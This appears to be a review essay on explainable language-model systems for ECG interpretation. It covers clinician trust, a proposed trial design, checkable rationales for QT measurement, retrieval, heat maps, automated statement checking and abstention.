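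In records from practice, the rate at which physicians changed computer ECG readings did not rise steadily with experience. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 readings. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years 28.4%. A change is not necessarily a correction, so these figures don't show which group caught the most errors.

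Experts may also be too ready to reject advice. Medical Economics reports that people often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do this most. An explanation could give such doctors a reason to accept a correct reading. Spitzer and colleagues found that the benefit of seeing the reasoning was similar across levels of experience, but their groups were too small to detect moderate differences.

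### The trial that is missing

A trial of ECG rationales would start with unselected hospital ECGs that a current language model had read, some correctly and some not. The model's real errors are better than planted ones because they may be harder to notice. Several cardiologists would establish the right diagnosis for each ECG and check every finding in the rationale against the tracing.

The researchers would then randomise clinicians to four groups: no AI, the model's diagnosis alone, the diagnosis with its rationale, or the diagnosis with general textbook information of the same length as the rationale. Comparing the last two groups would show whether any effect came from checkable evidence or just from more medical text. All three AI groups would see the same diagnoses, which would avoid the main problem in Spitzer and colleagues' trial.

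The rationales would also need to vary separately in the correctness of the answer and the quality of the evidence, as Chanda and colleagues propose. For ECGs, this would mean including right diagnoses with true findings, right diagnoses with a false finding, wrong diagnoses with a false finding, and wrong diagnoses with true findings that do not justify them. Comparing the two kinds of wrong diagnosis would show whether clinicians catch errors of perception more easily than errors of deduction.

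The main result should be the clinicians' balanced accuracy in judging the model, which is the average of the share of right diagnoses they accept and the share of wrong ones they reject. A rationale could not raise this score merely by making clinicians more trusting or more suspicious. The researchers would also report the two rates separately, with reading time, confidence, trust and the treatment each clinician chose. Some clinicians should read the ECG before seeing the model's answer and others after, because Cabitza and colleagues report that the order affected accuracy.

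Such a trial would have to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose clinicians accept 40% of wrong diagnoses without a rationale, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30% at the usual 5% threshold. The number of readings with a wrong diagnosis that each group needs is about:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353$$

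If each clinician saw six wrong diagnoses, each group would need about 59 clinicians, and more in practice because readings by the same person tend to be similar. Spitzer and colleagues had only 92 readings with a wrong diagnosis in the group that saw the reasoning. Recruiting both cardiologists and emergency doctors, and giving some of them a time limit, would require even more clinicians but would show whether a rationale still helps the people most likely to read an urgent ECG alone.

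## What would a rationale that clinicians can check look like?

A clinician could confirm or reject each statement in a checkable rationale by looking at a specific place on the tracing or in a named reference. The rationale needs six parts: the finding, the leads and beats that show it, the measured value, the threshold and its source, the inference to a diagnosis, and any remaining uncertainty. Developers have built systems that supply some of these parts. There is much less evidence that the parts are accurate, because most tests scored the report's wording or its diagnosis.

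### One prolonged QT interval, explained twice

Suppose a man's ECG has a QT interval of 440 ms and 0.8 seconds between beats, which is a heart rate of 75. Bazett's formula gives:

$$\text{QTc} = \frac{440}{\sqrt{0.8}} \approx 492 \text{ ms}$$

This is above the 450 ms limit for men, so the interval is prolonged. The table compares a checkable rationale for this ECG with a fluent one that reaches the same conclusion from an invented QT.

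| Part | Checkable rationale | Fluent rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Prolonged QT interval | Marked QT prolongation |
| Leads and beats | Lead V3, fourth beat | None given |
| Measured values | QT 440 ms (11 small squares); 0.8 s between beats (20 small squares) | QT 480 ms; heart rate 75 |
| Calculation | Bazett's formula: 492 ms | "Corrected for rate": 537 ms |
| Threshold and source | 450 ms for men, from the 2009 AHA/ACCF/HRS statement | "The normal limit of 450 ms" |
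| Inference | Above the limit, so prolonged | Above the limit, so prolonged |
| Uncertainty | Moving the end of the T wave by half a small square gives 470 to 514 ms | None given |

The arithmetic, the limit and the diagnosis in the fluent version are all correct. Only the QT of 480 ms is false, and a clinician who counts 11 small squares instead of 12 can see that. But the fluent version doesn't name a lead, and the QT can differ by 50 ms between leads in a healthy person. A clinician who measures 440 ms in V3 would have to check the other leads to rule out that the 480 ms came from one of them. If the rationale names the lead and beat, the clinician needs to make only one measurement.

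The invented number could also change the treatment. A QTc of 537 ms is above 500 ms, the highest of three severity thresholds that the FDA uses in drug trials, according to Rautaharju and colleagues. A doctor might stop a useful drug at 537 ms but only watch the patient more closely at 492 ms.

The rationale needs to cite a source for its threshold because limits differ, as they did between ECG-R1's textbook and the Göttingen physicians. Alqarawi and Allwaim (2024), in *Prevalence and predictors of false positive QTc prolongation by the automated measurement*, used even higher limits of 470 ms for men and 480 ms for women. Rautaharju and colleagues also recommend that every report name the correction formula. In this example, Fridericia's formula gives 474 ms, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of formula.

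Clinicians also need to know whether a number came from software or from the language model's own reading of the ECG image. Some developers have deliberately hidden this. *CAMEL* (2026) introduces a language model that forecasts heart problems from ECGs. The instructions for generating its example dialogues sensibly require individual measurements and arithmetic before each final value, but they also forbid any mention of software and any statistic that contradicts the diagnosis. A model trained on such dialogues could show its working and still leave out the measurement that should have changed its answer.

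### Leaving the measuring to other software

A language model can rely on separate tools for measurements. In *ECG-Agent* (2026), the model selects a classifier, a measurement program or an explanation tool to suit the question, runs it, and puts the result into a sentence. *MEETI* (2025) supplies measurements for individual beats, so a recording with ten visible heartbeats comes with ten QRS durations. With such a list, a rationale could refer to a specific beat.

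The quality of the rationale then depends on the measurement program. ECG-Agent uses NeuroKit2, which missed 14% of QRS onsets when Oh and colleagues tested it. Commercial software can also be unreliable on the QT interval. Alqarawi and Allwaim compared an ECG machine's QTc with a physician's manual measurement on 567 consecutive ECGs from a Saudi university hospital. The machine reported a long QT on 78 ECGs, of which the physician's measurement confirmed only 25 (32%). The machine also missed four of the 29 long QTs that the physician found. The odds of a false alarm were roughly three times as high in patients with abnormal rhythms, but this estimate is imprecise because there were few such patients.

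Some of this disagreement is about definitions. The physician drew a tangent to the steepest part of the T wave's downslope and took the point where it met the baseline as the end of the wave. Rautaharju and colleagues warn that this method can underestimate the QT. The physician also adjusted for wide QRS complexes, which the machine did not. Clinicians need to know how the software found the end of the T wave, so a rationale that reports "QTc 475 ms" without that information is incomplete.

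Clinicians may have no single beat against which to check a reported QT interval. *The development and validation of an easy to use automatic QT-interval algorithm* explains that ECG machines measure the interval on an average of the recorded beats, often by methods that users can't inspect.

A simple remedy is to mark on the tracing where the software placed the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave, because a misplaced mark is much easier to notice than a wrong number. In 2009, Rautaharju and colleagues asked manufacturers to offer a display for checking these points, and considered it essential that someone visually confirm any long QT a computer reports.

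### Putting a textbook in the prompt

Another approach is to give the model the diagnostic criteria. Vuong, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs*, had language models condense ECG textbooks and guideline material into one interpretation guide, which they include with every ECG. The system works in three steps:

1. A neural network looks at an image of the ECG and gives a probability for each of the five broad PTB-XL classes.
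2. A method called Grad-CAM produces heat maps for the network's three likeliest classes.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite receives the ECG image, the heat maps, the probabilities and the guide, and writes a report.

The report has separate fields for findings, a short impression, evidence, agreement between the sources of evidence, confidence and recommendations. Each item of evidence names a lead, a feature and a reason, which is half of what clinicians need to check a rationale. But none of the inputs includes a measured interval. If the report gives a QT in milliseconds, Gemini must have estimated it from the picture or made it up. The guide can provide the 450 ms limit, but not the patient's measurement, such as 440 ms, to compare with it.

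Vuong and colleagues report that the guide raised the average BERTScore from 0.818 to 0.953. BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts, and 1 is a perfect match. They scored only the impression, so the result doesn't measure whether the leads and features in the evidence field were right. A report that gave a QT of 480 ms instead of 440 ms would probably score almost the same. The guide may have raised the score mainly by making the impressions sound more like standard diagnostic statements.

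The scores also look odd. The researchers compared the English impressions with the original German reports and with English translations of those reports. The system without the guide has the same precision (0.816) and recall (0.821) in both comparisons, which is unlikely when the references are in different languages.

Two language models used as judges rated the reports written with the guide better in 62% and 76% of comparisons on 192 ECGs. Vuong and colleagues also mention a small expert review but give no figures for it. They conclude that the guide reduces invented statements, but they did not count them. The neural network also missed 56% of the ECGs labelled as heart attacks in the sample they used to choose it, and a textbook can't restore a finding that this first step missed.

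### Borrowing a similar patient's report

Retrieval systems look up text for each ECG instead of using a fixed guide. The text need not be a guideline: in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Electrocardiogram-Language Models*, Song, Han and colleagues (2025) search a library for the recording most similar to the new one, then give a small language model the matching recording's diagnostic report.

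| Test set | Exact-match accuracy without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ECG-Chat Instruct | 9.7% | 18.3% |
| ECG-QA, PTB-XL recordings | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| ECG-QA, MIMIC-IV-ECG recordings | 27.2% | 57.8% |

Accuracy depended on the content of the retrieved report. On ECG-Chat Instruct, it fell to 8.2% when the researchers replaced the reports with dashes. Retrieving ten reports worked slightly worse than retrieving one. A model trained with retrieval but tested without it scored 7.2%, lower than a model that had never used retrieval.

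The gain may have been large on one collection and small on the other because the most similar report, which the model could copy, was often the patient's own. This could have happened if the library included other recordings of the test patient, or the other half of the same recording, since Song and colleagues cut recordings into five-second pieces. They don't say whether the library left these out. Patients in a hospital collection such as MIMIC-IV-ECG often have several ECGs, while most in PTB-XL have only one.

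Even without such overlap, another patient's report is a poor basis for a rationale. It may help the model reach the right diagnosis, but it can't show that this patient's QT is 440 ms. If the model repeats a finding from the retrieved report, that finding may not be on the tracing the clinician checks.

### Heat maps

Grad-CAM is one of many methods for producing heat maps. *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, an early paper on its use with ECGs, presented the maps as a way to explain the reasoning behind a model's decisions. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Signal or noise?* They used 873,710 ECGs from Utrecht to train ten copies of a classifier for each of nine diagnoses, then compared twelve heat map methods.

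Different methods often highlighted different parts of the same ECG for the same model. The same method could also give different maps for two copies of a classifier trained on the same data that differed only in their random starting values. The average correlation between such maps was about 0.5.

The researchers then altered the 30% of data points that each method ranked as most important. If a map shows what the classifier relies on, altering those points should ruin its performance. With SmoothGrad, the AUC fell from above 95% to about 50%, the same as guessing. With Grad-CAM, it fell only to 92%, so the classifier was mostly relying on something else. SmoothGrad's fault was that its maps still partly resembled the originals after the researchers replaced everything the model had learned with random numbers.

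These classifiers read the voltages of an averaged beat rather than images, so the results may not carry over exactly to the system of Vuong and colleagues. The results are still a bad sign for that system, because it instructs Gemini to treat the Grad-CAM map as the primary evidence.

Even a reliable heat map would not name the feature that mattered. Arends and colleagues propose a scale of explanations that starts with highlighting a region, then moves to naming the feature, explaining why it supports the diagnosis, and finally combining it with the patient's history as an expert would. The scale classifies explanations by what they contain, not by whether they are true, so a language model can reach the top level without having measured anything. Two correctly placed marks on the QT interval are only a form of highlighting, but they are much easier to check.

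### Checking each statement before the clinician sees it

Software can also compare a draft report with the measurements and remove or flag statements that lack support. Irankhah and colleagues tested this on reports that GPT-4.1-mini wrote with retrieved criteria. The check withdrew 647 uses of a criterion. The measurements contradicted only eight, and the other 639 involved criteria that the software had no numerical test for, such as those about blood potassium or the drug digoxin. The check kept 268 of the 269 uses that a second measurement program supported.

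This filter is useful, but it removes statements it can't test as well as false ones. It also doesn't change the diagnoses, so a wrong diagnosis can stay in the report after the check has deleted the evidence for it. About 10% of the reports named a diagnosis absent from the expert labels, both before and after the check, and the figure was 23% in a more complete count.

Passing the check doesn't establish a diagnosis either. The researchers could compare 204 retained uses with cardiologists' statements, and the cardiologists had recorded the matching finding in only 27.5% of them.

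In *ATRIA*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the checker. Their company's ECG software supplies the findings and measurements, GPT-5 mini writes the report, and a separate GPT-5 mini agent looks for statements that the stored results don't support. One statement in their example describes a QTc of 444 ms as borderline and gives limits of 450 ms for men and 460 ms for women. The checker confirmed that 444 ms was in the stored results and correctly flagged the limits as having no source. But the statement also contradicts itself, because 444 ms is below both limits, and the published verdict doesn't mention this.

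The same checker flagged a true statement, that voltage criteria for a thickened left ventricle have limited sensitivity, because the stored results didn't contain it. It would have passed a wrong QT interval if the stored results contained the same error, because it doesn't check the tracing. The paper demonstrates four cases and gives no error rates. Checkers that test findings against the signal also reject true findings and accept false ones, as Xu and colleagues found with their code-based checker.

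Because checkers make mistakes, showing clinicians the statements that fail seems safer than silently deleting them from an ECG rationale. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system for diabetes screening, marks each check as passed, flagged or skipped and shows the clinician the result, without ever changing the report. If a diagnosis of long QT depends on a value that failed the check, the clinician should see the failure next to the diagnosis. The "skipped" label is also useful because it separates statements that the software couldn't test from those it found to be false.

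### Borderline values and unreadable tracings

Sometimes a system should not report a value. Rautaharju and colleagues advise against correcting the QT for heart rate when the time between beats varies a lot, as in atrial fibrillation, or when the end of the T wave is unclear. If a patient in atrial fibrillation has a QT of 400 ms and intervals between beats that range from 0.6 to 1.0 seconds, Bazett's formula gives a corrected QT (QTc) anywhere from 516 to 400 ms. A system could therefore pick an interval that makes the QTc look either prolonged or normal. It should report the atrial fibrillation, decline to give a single-beat QTc, and still interpret the rest of the ECG.

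Disagreement between leads is another warning sign. Rautaharju and colleagues recommend using the lead with the longest QT, but if its QT differs from that in the other leads by more than 40 ms, the measurement may be wrong and the reader should consider the neighbouring leads.

A system could call a result borderline if the likely measurement error could move it across the limit. If the QT is uncertain by 20 ms either way, the QTc in the worked example would be between 470 and 514 ms, which is prolonged throughout the range. With the same uncertainty, a QT of 410 ms would give a QTc of 458 ms with a range of 436 to 481 ms, which would be borderline for a man. The size of the error has to come from tests on similar ECGs, because a model's stated confidence may be as unreliable as its measurement.

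Standard wording for uncertain findings and poor recordings already exists. Part II of the AHA/ACC/HRS recommendations (Mason, Hancock and Gettes, 2007) lists approved statements for ECG reports, including "uninterpretable ECG", "poor-quality data" and "artifact", along with modifiers such as "borderline", "possible" and "probable". Developers can also instruct models to be cautious, as Selivanov and colleagues did when they told some of the models they tested to say when a finding was uncertain "rather than inventing it". But a model can't reliably follow that instruction if it can't tell a clear T wave from an unclear one.

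Abstaining can also make a system look better than it is. A model that misreads 20 of 100 ECGs could decline to read the 40 hardest, misread 5 of the remaining 60 and report an error rate of 8%. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) argues that an error rate for defibrillator software means little without the share of cases that received a decision.

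Clinicians may also react to an abstention in ways that harm patients. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians chose treatments for simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. The researchers withheld potentially harmful AI predictions and told the clinicians that the AI had abstained. This reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but the clinicians more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment. The researchers assumed that the system could identify its own harmful predictions, which a real system would do imperfectly.

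An ECG system should therefore make it hard to mistake a missing value for a normal one. For example, it could report "QTc not calculated because the rhythm is irregular; average the QT over several beats," which gives the clinician a reason and a next step. Alqarawi and Allwaim averaged the QT by hand over five beats in patients with atrial fibrillation.
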